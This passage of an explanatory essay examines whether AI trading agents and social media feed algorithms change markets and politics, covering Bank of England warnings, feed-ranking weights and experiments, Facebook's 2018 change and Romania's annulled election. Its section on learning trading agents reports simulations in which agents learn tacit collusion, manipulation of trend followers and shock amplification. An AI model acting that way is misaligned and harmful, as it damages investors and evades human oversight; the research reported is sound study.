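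The crisis therefore shows that a market can greatly affect pensions and politics, but not that machine trading has done so. To do similar damage, trading programs would probably need to hold large positions bought with borrowed money, or trigger selling by investors who do.

### Would trading programs that learn be different?

Most of the programs discussed so far follow rules that people wrote. A learning agent instead finds its own rules by trial and error, repeating the actions that earn the most reward. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024) considered what such agents might do to markets. Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, worried that the self-reinforcing selling of flash crashes might spread to "algorithms with much larger positions".

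Hall described two imaginary programs. The first, "Val", trades on its estimate of what an asset is worth. If Val does better than human traders, money moves to programs like it, and they may all make the same mistake when conditions change. As more money follows one strategy, the profit on each trade shrinks, so traders borrow more to keep their returns up. Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. The second program, "Flo", trades on predictions of what other traders will do. Flo might learn that unstable markets are the most profitable, and so learn to make a shock worse.

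Economists have simulated some of the behaviour in the Val and Flo thought experiments. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) built an artificial market in which several speculators have private information about an asset's value. Each speculator uses reinforcement learning (learning by reward) to maximise its own profit over many rounds of trading. The speculators cannot communicate, and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

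The simulated speculators nevertheless learned to limit their trading. If two speculators know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and both buy heavily, the price jumps and leaves little profit for either. If both buy less, the price stays low for longer and each earns more. Hall reported that in some conditions the simulated speculators earned almost as much as a full cartel would.

The programs reached this result in two ways. When prices were not already efficient and there was little random trading to obscure what others were doing, they learned to punish a rival who traded too aggressively. When there was more random trading, they all learned to trade too cautiously. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, attributes the second pattern to learning biases that the programs share, and notes that it can persist even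 in efficient markets. In both cases, prices contained less information and other investors found it harder to trade. Outside the exchange, share prices could then give managers poorer guidance, as Weller worried.

The simulation assumes that the speculators have private information, meet repeatedly and learn in similar ways, but real trading firms use different methods and face new rivals. In experiments on sellers' prices, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two language-model agents settled into lasting collusion after about 195 rounds on average, but a language model paired with a simpler learning program did not. Other simulations give less worrying results for trading itself. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes work by Colliard and colleagues (2022), who simulated market makers that learn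 to set prices. These programs priced more competitively when they faced a greater risk of trading with someone better informed.

Speculators might also learn strategies other than holding back. Newer research involving Dou and Goldstein considers AI that can plan. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Economists have long known that human speculators could do this by buying early to start a rise, waiting for trend followers to join in, and selling to them at the higher price. The danger depends on whether there are enough trend followers and whether they keep chasing prices after losing money that way.

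This kind of coordination would matter more outside the exchange than the cautious trading in the earlier simulation, because exploiting trend followers pushes prices away from the facts, whereas cautious trading makes prices slower to reflect them. If the trend followers had also borrowed heavily, a fall in prices could force them to sell, much as it forced the pension funds to sell in 2022. The forced selling is conjecture, since a simulated market contains only the investors that its designers put in.

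Programs might also trade alike without any coordination. Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis* describes an experiment in which Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, and his colleagues gave seven language models 64 scenarios about a stock, varying analysts' opinions, recent price movements, valuation and volatility. More capable models gave more similar answers even as these inputs changed. If many investors relied on such models, they might crowd into the same shares, although Klement notes that AI-driven investors do not yet account for a large part of trading. Investors who agree about a share also don't all have to sell it at once unless something, such as a debt, forces them to.

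### The Bank of England's warnings

Hall stressed in 2024 that these were future risks and that trading firms were being cautious. He wanted firms to test learning agents in simulated markets, limit their losses, and maintain human oversight, including a kill switch for each algorithm. In October 2025 he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* by the journalist Les Commons. He said regulators would keep watching for herding and for closer links between important markets such as gilts.

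The Bank has changed its assessment of current use less than its view of what might come next. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to the same committee and rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She said in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

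By June, Breeden was discussing much stronger controls. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She asked whether markets would need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI caused a meltdown. This goes well beyond Hall's proposal, which would let a firm turn off its own program. CNA reported the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank of England had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. But Breeden presented the market-wide switch as a topic for research and announced no plan to build one.

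A market-wide switch would also have some of the weaknesses of a circuit breaker. It could stop faulty programs from trading with one another, but an investor who needed to sell to pay debts would still owe the money. Some investors might also rush to sell before the switch took effect, as they apparently did with China's circuit breaker in 2016. A switch for a single program would avoid this problem, but only if the firm could tell that its own program was at fault. If prices fall while every program is doing what its owner intended, there may be no obvious program to turn off.

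In November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee warned that AI agents responding to similar information could amplify price swings of this sort and speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each agent worked as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Speed matters because people who withdraw first from a troubled fund can get today's price, while those who remain bear the cost of hurried sales. If agents could move savings within minutes, regulators would have less time to respond than the Bank had in 2022. However, the committee judged that the use of such agents in the most important financial functions was limited.

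Two weeks earlier, Hall had warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of bids and offers, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. In Project Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements are now simulating markets to study how AI agents behave as portfolio managers.

Milliken and Seers write in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank, in its November report on financial stability, was less worried about trading agents than about the debts of companies building data centres and share prices that depended on future AI profits. Those risks could reach savers and lenders even if humans made every trade.

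Survey figures help explain why the committee called the use of agents limited. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, surveyed firms about AI in 2026, and 105 completed the full survey, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Business Quarter reports that 80% of these firms used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms and had conditional autonomy at 22%, but only 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy. The figures cover all kinds of financial work, so they don't show how many of the agents trade. They also don't show how much borrowed money the agents control, and borrowing mattered more than speed in the gilt crisis.

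## Do feed algorithms change what people think about politics?

A quarter of US adults tell the Pew Research Center that social media is their main source of news, and half say they get news there at least sometimes. For most of them, software chooses which posts they see first. Trading programs affect people outside the exchange mainly through prices and costs, but a feed algorithm could affect politics more directly by changing what voters read.

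### How software ranks a feed

Most feed algorithms rank posts by predicting how the user will react to them. For each post that a user might see, the software estimates the chance that the user will like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. It multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen for that reaction and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals go to the top.

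In the spring of 2023, Twitter (now X) published the weights its algorithm used to score posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes this as the first time a major social media platform had released such a formula. Social Media Today, a trade publication, lists eight reactions that added to a post's score. A like was worth 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75.

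Suppose the software has to rank two posts for the same user. Post A is a newspaper's report on a city budget, and Post B is an activist's complaint about it. The user is four times as likely to like or repost A, but more likely to get into an argument under B.

| Reaction | Weight | Chance for A | A's points | Chance for B | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
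| Repost | 1 | 4% | 0.040 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 1% | 0.750 |
| Total | | | 0.350 | | 1.325 |

B's score is almost four times A's, so B appears first. It ranks higher because replies count for much more than likes, and people reply to posts they disagree with. Nothing in the formula refers to politics or anger. The example leaves out the points the formula subtracted when a user seemed likely to report a post or ask to see less of its author.

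Other rules then adjust the scores. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found a default setting in the older public code that multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author. B would drop to 0.99 and still rank first. Twitter also boosted authors who paid for a subscription. Messing wrote in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (2023) that this could double an author's score among non-followers and quadruple it among followers. If the newspaper subscribed and the user followed it, A's score would rise to 1.40, enough to beat B. The increase in readers could be larger or smaller than the increase in score, because it depends on what else is competing for the same place in the feed.

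The published weights applied only at one point in time. Messing, who read the release within days, put a reply at 27 times the value of a repost, twice the figure in the later list, and the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter had already changed the file once. The audit found 30 weight settings in the code, all with a default of zero, because the company keeps the real values elsewhere. Twitter also withheld the trained models that produce the probabilities, so outsiders could check the arithmetic but couldn't work out which posts a particular person would see.

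X has since replaced this system. Musk said AI alone had run the feed since November 2025, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. A model called Phoenix, based on Musk's chatbot Grok, now predicts each user's reactions from the last 128 posts the user engaged with. The final score is still a weighted combination of the predicted reactions, according to X.

The weights had changed when X released more of its code in August 2026, according to a Business Insider reading relayed by Social Media Today. Likes and reposts still add about 0.5 and 1, but a reply adds only about 5, and copying a post's link adds 20. A report subtracts 234 points and a tap on "not interested" subtracts 43. The newer list has no bonus for replies that the author engages with. With the same chances of likes, reposts and replies as before, A would now score 0.19 and B about 0.24. If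 there were even a 0.2% chance that the user would tap "not interested" on B, A would rank first. A company can therefore reverse the order of a news report and an argument for millions of people by editing a few numbers.

X still keeps some of the system private. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the August release left out the programs that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks X's rules. In *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers told Engadget that an earlier release did not give them the kind of transparency they needed to understand the feed. Even with the complete code, researchers would need experiments to learn how people respond to what they read.

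### What ranking does to the politics in a feed

Twitter's algorithm already favoured the political right before Musk bought the company in 2022. When Twitter introduced the algorithm in 2016, it kept a random group of users on a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. A team that included Twitter's own researchers used this group to compare how widely politicians' posts spread with and without the algorithm in seven countries (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, 2022). In six of them, the algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The team found no evidence that it favoured extreme parties over moderate ones.

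The audit had nearly two million accounts in its chronological group, but it measured only whose posts people saw. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also measured people's opinions. They studied X users in the United States in the summer of 2023, several hundred of whom installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in each kind of feed.

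| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Conservative posts gained more from the algorithm than liberal ones, but these users still saw almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. News changed much more, with the algorithm cutting posts from news organisations by more than half and filling much of the space with posts from entertainers and activists. The algorithm also favoured posts that were already popular. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological one.

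The algorithm raised the conservative share of political content for Democrats as well as for Republicans and independents, so it did not simply show people more of their own side. Among Democrats, the share rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the algorithmic feed. Among Republicans and independents, it rose from 52.4% to 54.2%.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiment

People who see different posts don't necessarily come to hold different opinions. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known test of this, on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, moved randomly chosen users to a chronological feed for three months and left others on the usual algorithm. More than 20,000 people took part on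 each platform.

The chronological feed led people to spend less time on the platforms and showed them more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. But the researchers did not detect any effect on people's political attitudes or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

Critics later questioned the experiment's comparison because, for part of the study, Meta was using emergency measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these measures reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feeds. In effect, the study compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm.

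Meta's users were assigned to the two feeds at random, so the comparison is still fair for the algorithm Meta was running in those months, and Guess and colleagues limited their conclusion to the study period. The objection matters more for readers who applied the result to Facebook's ordinary ranking. Without the emergency measures, the two feeds might have differed more, and their effects might have too.

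Facebook's users had been exposed to its algorithm for a long time before the study began, which would also have limited the experiment in any other year. The researchers could measure the effect of removing the algorithm, but not the effect it had when people first got it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues could test both feeds on X in 2023 because users could choose between a "For you" tab, which the algorithm ranked, and a chronological "Following" tab. Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one.

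The survey company YouGov recruited people who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They ran the study without X's cooperation. Of the 6,043 people who started, 4,965 completed the final survey.

This produced two experiments, one with the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and one with the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed. Each compared people who switched to the other feed with those who stayed. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These indicate how far chance alone might have moved each estimate.

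| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9, not significant |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0, not significant |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8, not significant |
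| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6, not significant |

Switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one moved opinions to the right. About 20% of people who stayed on the chronological feed thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with about 25% of those who switched to the algorithm. The intervals are wide, so the true effect on this question could be less than one percentage point or as much as ten.

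When researchers ask many questions, a few answers will differ between groups by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. The algorithm moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly enough to move the middle person in a group of 100 five places in that direction. If the algorithm had no effect, a difference this big would turn up about four times in a thousand.

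Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. This is plausible, but a seven-week study can't show whether the feed changes identities slowly or not at all.

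The effect seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the study had too few participants to be sure. If the pattern is real, the algorithm mostly pushed people further in a direction they were already open to.

### Why did switching it off do nothing?

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026) that the team found the asymmetry most striking. If the algorithm moves people to the right, one might expect them to move back when they stop using it.

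The experiment that switched the algorithm off had enough data to detect a full reversal. It had three times as many participants as the one that switched it on, so its estimates are more precise. A full reversal would have moved the index by about −0.12 standard deviations. The measured change was +0.02, and its reported significance level implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. That interval rules out a reversal of anything like the same size within seven weeks.

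Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts that people followed explain this. They obtained lists of the accounts followed by 2,387 participants. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of people who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. The algorithm also made people more likely to follow political activists, and the whole increase was in follows of conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts that people followed.

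Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts that each post once a day. She tries the algorithmic feed, which shows her posts from people she has never heard of, and she follows ten activists she finds there. When she goes back to the chronological feed, ten of the 110 posts she sees each day still come from those activists.

The study found a similar pattern in real feeds. At the end of the seven weeks, the researchers examined people's chronological feeds, including those of people who were using the algorithm and would have seen these posts only if they had changed tabs. Among people whom the experiment had moved to the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, with an interval from 2.6 to 15.5. The groups had not differed in this way before the experiment.

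Suppose the woman has already used the algorithm for years when a researcher moves her to a chronological feed and compares her with a similar woman who keeps the algorithm. Both still follow the activists and hold whatever opinions they picked up from them. The researcher finds no difference between the two women, even if the algorithm changed both of them long ago. A null result from switching an algorithm off therefore can't show that the algorithm never affected users.

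This reasoning might account for the null result on Facebook and Instagram, but nobody has shown that Facebook's algorithm led users to follow accounts that then changed their views. People on Facebook also see many posts from friends and family, whom they did not find through an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues say researchers still need to test what happens when other platforms switch their algorithms on.

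Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit the same explanation, because those people lose the posts from accounts they follow as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. But leaving Facebook also frees up time and removes everything else on the site, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of followed accounts.

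### Does the influence last?

The X experiment provides only indirect evidence of persistence, because no participant was first given the algorithm and then had it taken away. The researchers found that opinions changed among people who were new to the algorithm but not among other people who had used it for some time. From this, they infer that the first group would have kept their changed opinions after losing the algorithm. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for a random group, switch it off again, and survey the same people months later.

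The inference depends on the two groups being alike, but people had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have been to college and more likely to use X for news. They had also changed the default setting. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted the figures so that the two groups matched on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. They accept that this can't rule out differences in personality. For example, people who want control over what they read might react more strongly to an algorithmic feed.

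If so, the algorithm may never have changed the larger group's opinions, and there would have been nothing to reverse. The evidence from followed accounts makes persistence more likely than this alternative, partly because users still follow the same accounts after the switch. In a chronological feed, they keep seeing an activist's posts unless they unfollow the activist, and most people have little reason to do so.

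The researchers also saved the feeds of 599 people at the end of the study. People who had switched the algorithm on saw much more conservative content than those who hadn't. People who had switched it off saw about as much conservative content as before, though they saw more news from both liberal and conservative outlets. Switching the algorithm off therefore didn't remove the material that seems to have changed people's minds when it was switched on. This fits the explanation based on followed accounts, but the sample is small.

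### Reranking hostile posts

The experiments on Meta's platforms and on X compared one complete feed with another. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) instead left X's algorithm on and moved only certain posts during the 2024 presidential campaign. They describe the results in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

Researchers built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds without the company's help. As each participant's feed loaded, the extension used a language model to look for posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or contempt for democratic norms. It moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others. The experiment lasted ten days and involved 1,256 people.

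Participants then rated the other party on a thermometer from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made their ratings about two degrees warmer, and seeing more made them about two degrees colder. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

Two degrees is a small change, but the experiment lasted only ten days and affected only part of what people read. The result also suggests that a feed can change how people feel about political parties. Neither Guess and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found any effect on affective polarization, possibly because they switched people between complete feeds, which changes many things at once. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed contained less uncivil language but more political content, and their effects could have cancelled out.

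The participants were already using X's algorithm, so the reranking experiment also shows that long exposure does not make people immune to further changes in their feeds. Switching off an algorithm may do little because it leaves the posts that matter in place, whereas the extension moved those posts. A platform could therefore probably make people's feelings about political parties slightly warmer or cooler if it chose to. The experiment doesn't establish that X's normal ranking has done so, because the researchers, not X, chose which posts to move.

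### How far the results stretch

All of these effects are small for any one person. A shift of five percentage points means that about 95 people in 100 would have given the same answer on either feed. The shift could still affect a lot of people across millions of users, but scaling it up to a whole country would be a mistake. It was found in active users who started on the chronological feed, who were a minority of active users even within the study. People who rarely open X would probably change less.

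Some people did not always use their assigned feed. About 85% said they had kept to it most of the time, and the browser extension recorded 89% compliance among those who ran it. The main estimates group people by assigned feed, so they slightly understate the effect of using it. People who had to change feeds were a little more likely to drop out (22.7%, against 20.9% of those who didn't), but the researchers' checks suggest that this did not produce the result.

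A harder problem is that X has changed since the experiment, which took place a year before Musk endorsed Trump and two years before Grok took over the ranking. Companies can also change an algorithm during a study without telling anyone. The 2023 results are good evidence that a feed algorithm can change political opinions, but not a reliable estimate of what X's feed does now. The effect could run in a different political direction on another platform or in another country, where other activists may be better at attracting replies.

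None of the experiments on feeds shows that an algorithm changed a vote. Gauthier and colleagues asked about policies, Trump and Ukraine, and people can change their minds about Zelensky without changing how they vote, especially if they still identify with the same party. The nearest evidence is a study in which people deactivated Facebook during the 2020 election. Those who left reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold set in advance. The study also measured the effect of the whole platform, not just the algorithm.

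Finally, each of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everybody else's stayed the same. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and those posts will appear in chronological feeds too. An experiment that compares two groups of readers would not detect this effect, because both groups would be reading the angrier posts.

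## Do feed algorithms change how parties, news publishers and elections work?

Feed ranking can change what parties, publishers and campaigners write even if it never changes a reader's mind, because they can see which posts spread and can then write similar ones. Those slogans and stories also reach people who don't use social media.

Experiments on individual users can miss most of a feed algorithm's effect, because parties adapt their posts to the algorithm and both groups of users see the adapted posts. Suppose half of a party's posts attack its rivals and half describe its own plans. Then a platform introduces an algorithm that makes each attack three times as likely to appear in a follower's feed as each post about plans. The party responds by posting more attacks, which soon make up 80% of its posts. If a researcher now moves some users to a chronological feed, attacks make up 80%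 of what they see from the party, compared with about 92% for users who keep the algorithm. The experiment finds a difference of 12 percentage points, but the share was 50% before the algorithm was introduced, so the full change is 42 points.

To measure the full change, researchers have to compare periods, countries or platforms in which different rules applied to everyone. These also differ in many other ways, so studies of parties and publishers provide much weaker evidence about causes than the feed experiments do.

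### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over professionally made content. He said research had shown that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

Leaked company documents show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared users might eventually leave, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) in the Wall Street Journal. Metz of CNN Business reports that the company came up with the new measure quickly in December 2017.

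Facebook used a points system to judge whether the change was working. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The reported values were the same for friendly and furious comments.

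A post by the online publisher BuzzFeed, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", was an early example of what this could reward. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment had counted as significant, the comments alone would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

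Political parties described the same pressure to Facebook, according to an internal report by two of its researchers in April 2019. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm change. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

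A change of policy would be a much bigger spillover than a change of tone, because it could affect people who never open Facebook. But these are the parties' own accounts. The 80% is one team's estimate, and a party that already wanted to attack its rivals might use the algorithm as an excuse. Still, the admission was unflattering, parties in several countries made similar ones, and Facebook's data scientists independently worried that the ranking rewarded outrage.

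In Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and society rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That period began before Facebook changed its ranking and included a national crisis, so we can't tell from the rise how much the algorithm contributed.

Kevin Reuning and colleagues studied the Facebook posts of local party organisations in the United States. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that shares of Republican posts doubled relative to shares of Democratic posts in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. The researchers said the ranking change might have been the cause but that it was difficult to be sure. Republican leaders had met Facebook executives in June 2018 to complain about the new ranking, so a party's complaint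 may be a poor guide to who eventually gains.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people would find ways to exploit any system of this kind and that Facebook had a team working to limit the damage. Both replies could be true and the parties could still be right, since an algorithm can make campaigning nastier in a country that was already divided.

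Facebook gained from the change. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. But the company gained no control over the parties' platforms, and nothing in the documents suggests that it wanted any. The parties changed their own behaviour to reach voters, so Facebook influenced them without converting its market power into political power.

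Facebook later undid part of the change. In spring 2020 it removed the boost it gave to civic and health posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare or comment on. Zuckerberg resisted extending this to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce interactions. In August 2021 the company expanded tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. The parties' reports date from 2019, too early to show whether the parties became less negative when the reward shrank, so we can't say how long the influence lasted.

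### What publishers lost

Facebook had warned that the 2018 change would reduce publishers' audiences. Hagey and Horwitz cite figures from the data company Comscore showing that traffic in the first half of 2018 was lower than in the previous six months by 12% at ABC News, 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for its local forums. News traffic also rises and falls with events, so the algorithm may not account for all of these losses. But Topix's former chief executive said that Facebook had been its main source of visitors, which makes the ranking change a plausible cause of its steep fall.

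Effects on jobs or ownership are harder to trace. Topix's owners sold the site in 2019, but other problems could have contributed to the sale. More than a dozen publishing executives told the Journal that the change was the final straw after years of shifting policies, and that they could no longer rely on Facebook for readers. BuzzFeed looked for readers elsewhere, which makes a publisher less exposed to Facebook's next ranking change but may leave it dependent on another company's algorithm.

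Twitter's algorithmic feed also showed posts from two major news publishers to fewer people. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, compared the chronological and algorithmic feeds of the same US users in February 2023. Their main analysis covers 376 people, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Posts from the Associated Press appeared in the chronological feeds of 52 people and the algorithmic feeds of 12. For the New York Times, the numbers were 56 and 23.

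Accounts that often linked to other websites lost exposure, as did officially verified businesses, and both characteristics are common among publishers. Accounts that posted more content that stirred up controversy or conflict gained exposure. A newspaper that wanted to recover its audience would have had a reason to post fewer links and stir up more conflict. The study doesn't show that any newspaper did so, and it measures associations rather than the effects of changing a single post.

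### Romania's annulled election

Stronger claims about elections often have little evidence. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) says that recommendation algorithms have already shifted electoral outcomes, but the only work he cites for this dates from 2014. Romania's 2024 presidential election is a more serious test, because a court cancelled the vote after reports of a campaign on TikTok.

Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist independent, unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December. According to the European Ombudsman, who later handled a complaint about access to documents on the case, the court based its decision on reports from Romanian and international authorities that alleged foreign influence, particularly through illicit funding of a social media campaign. A court can annul an election on such grounds without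 knowing how many votes the campaign won.

In *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*, Dumitrescu quotes the European Commission's spokesman as saying that Romanian authorities sent the Commission classified documents alleging that bots had amplified massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok. According to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România*, TikTok reported removing six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians in 2024, and more than 5,500 pieces of election-related content. This supports the claim that people tried to manipulate the platform, but it doesn't show how many voters they reached or that all six networks supported Georgescu.

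The campaign group Global Witness tested TikTok's "For You" feed and found that it strongly favoured Georgescu over his rival Elena Lasconi. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* notes that the difference might be due to manipulation or to the behaviour of ordinary users.

These two explanations are hard to separate because a feed algorithm ranks posts by predicted reactions. Suppose a thousand fake accounts watch and share a candidate's video. The software may then predict that real people will like it and show it to more of them. If many do, the software shows it more widely still, and the fake accounts soon make up only a small part of its audience. An investigator looking at the final totals can't easily tell whether the video would have spread without them. Neither explanation requires anyone at TikTok to have wanted Georgescu to win.

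The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 and had reached no conclusion almost two years later. It is investigating TikTok's recommendations, its rules on political advertising, and whether the company took enough account of Romania's language and regional circumstances, according to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*. In February 2026 the Commission's spokesman called the company "extremely cooperative" (Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026)). That October he said the Commission was also using evidence from other European elections. Sources told Digi24, a Romanian broadcaster, that the investigation might end in late 2026 or early 2027 (*România a transmis „date confidențiale” la Bruxelles* (2026)).

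Nobody has shown that TikTok's algorithm decided the first round. To show this, investigators would need to estimate how many voters saw videos only because of the algorithm, and how many of them voted differently as a result. Investigators can't work out the second number from view counts, because a candidate's videos may spread when he is already becoming popular. The feed experiments don't provide it either, because they measured opinions, and did so on other platforms and in another country.

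The effect on Romania's institutions is much clearer than the effect on its voters. The annulment cancelled a national election, however many votes the campaign had moved. But it responded to what people had allegedly done with a platform and how they had paid for it, so it is weak evidence about what the software would have done by itself. Georgescu's first place did not give him the presidency, and there is no sign that TikTok gained any say in Romanian politics.

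### Elon Musk and his own posts

A platform's owner can exploit its ranking without fake accounts. After Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he could tell its engineers to change the algorithm, and there is good evidence that some change favoured him a few months later. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) repeat a report that Musk had about 80 engineers boost his posts after President Biden's tweet about the Super Bowl outperformed his own. Musk disputed the press reports.

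*Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli, 2024) compared Musk's and Biden's accounts around that time. Between 13 and 16 February 2023, views of Musk's posts rose far above their level at the start of the month, while views of Biden's did not. People who saw Musk's posts were no more likely than before to like them or respond in other ways, which suggests that the algorithm showed the posts to more people, not that the posts had become more appealing.

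The effects reached other platforms. Words from Musk's tweets spread 70% more widely in Instagram posts about him, and 62% more widely in Facebook posts about him, than they had earlier in the month. A smaller increase on Reddit could have been chance. Journalists were also covering the row over the algorithm, which may account for some of the spread. On Twitter, #BlockElon became the top trending hashtag on 15 February. The number of new people quoting Musk jumped for a few days and then returned to its previous trend.

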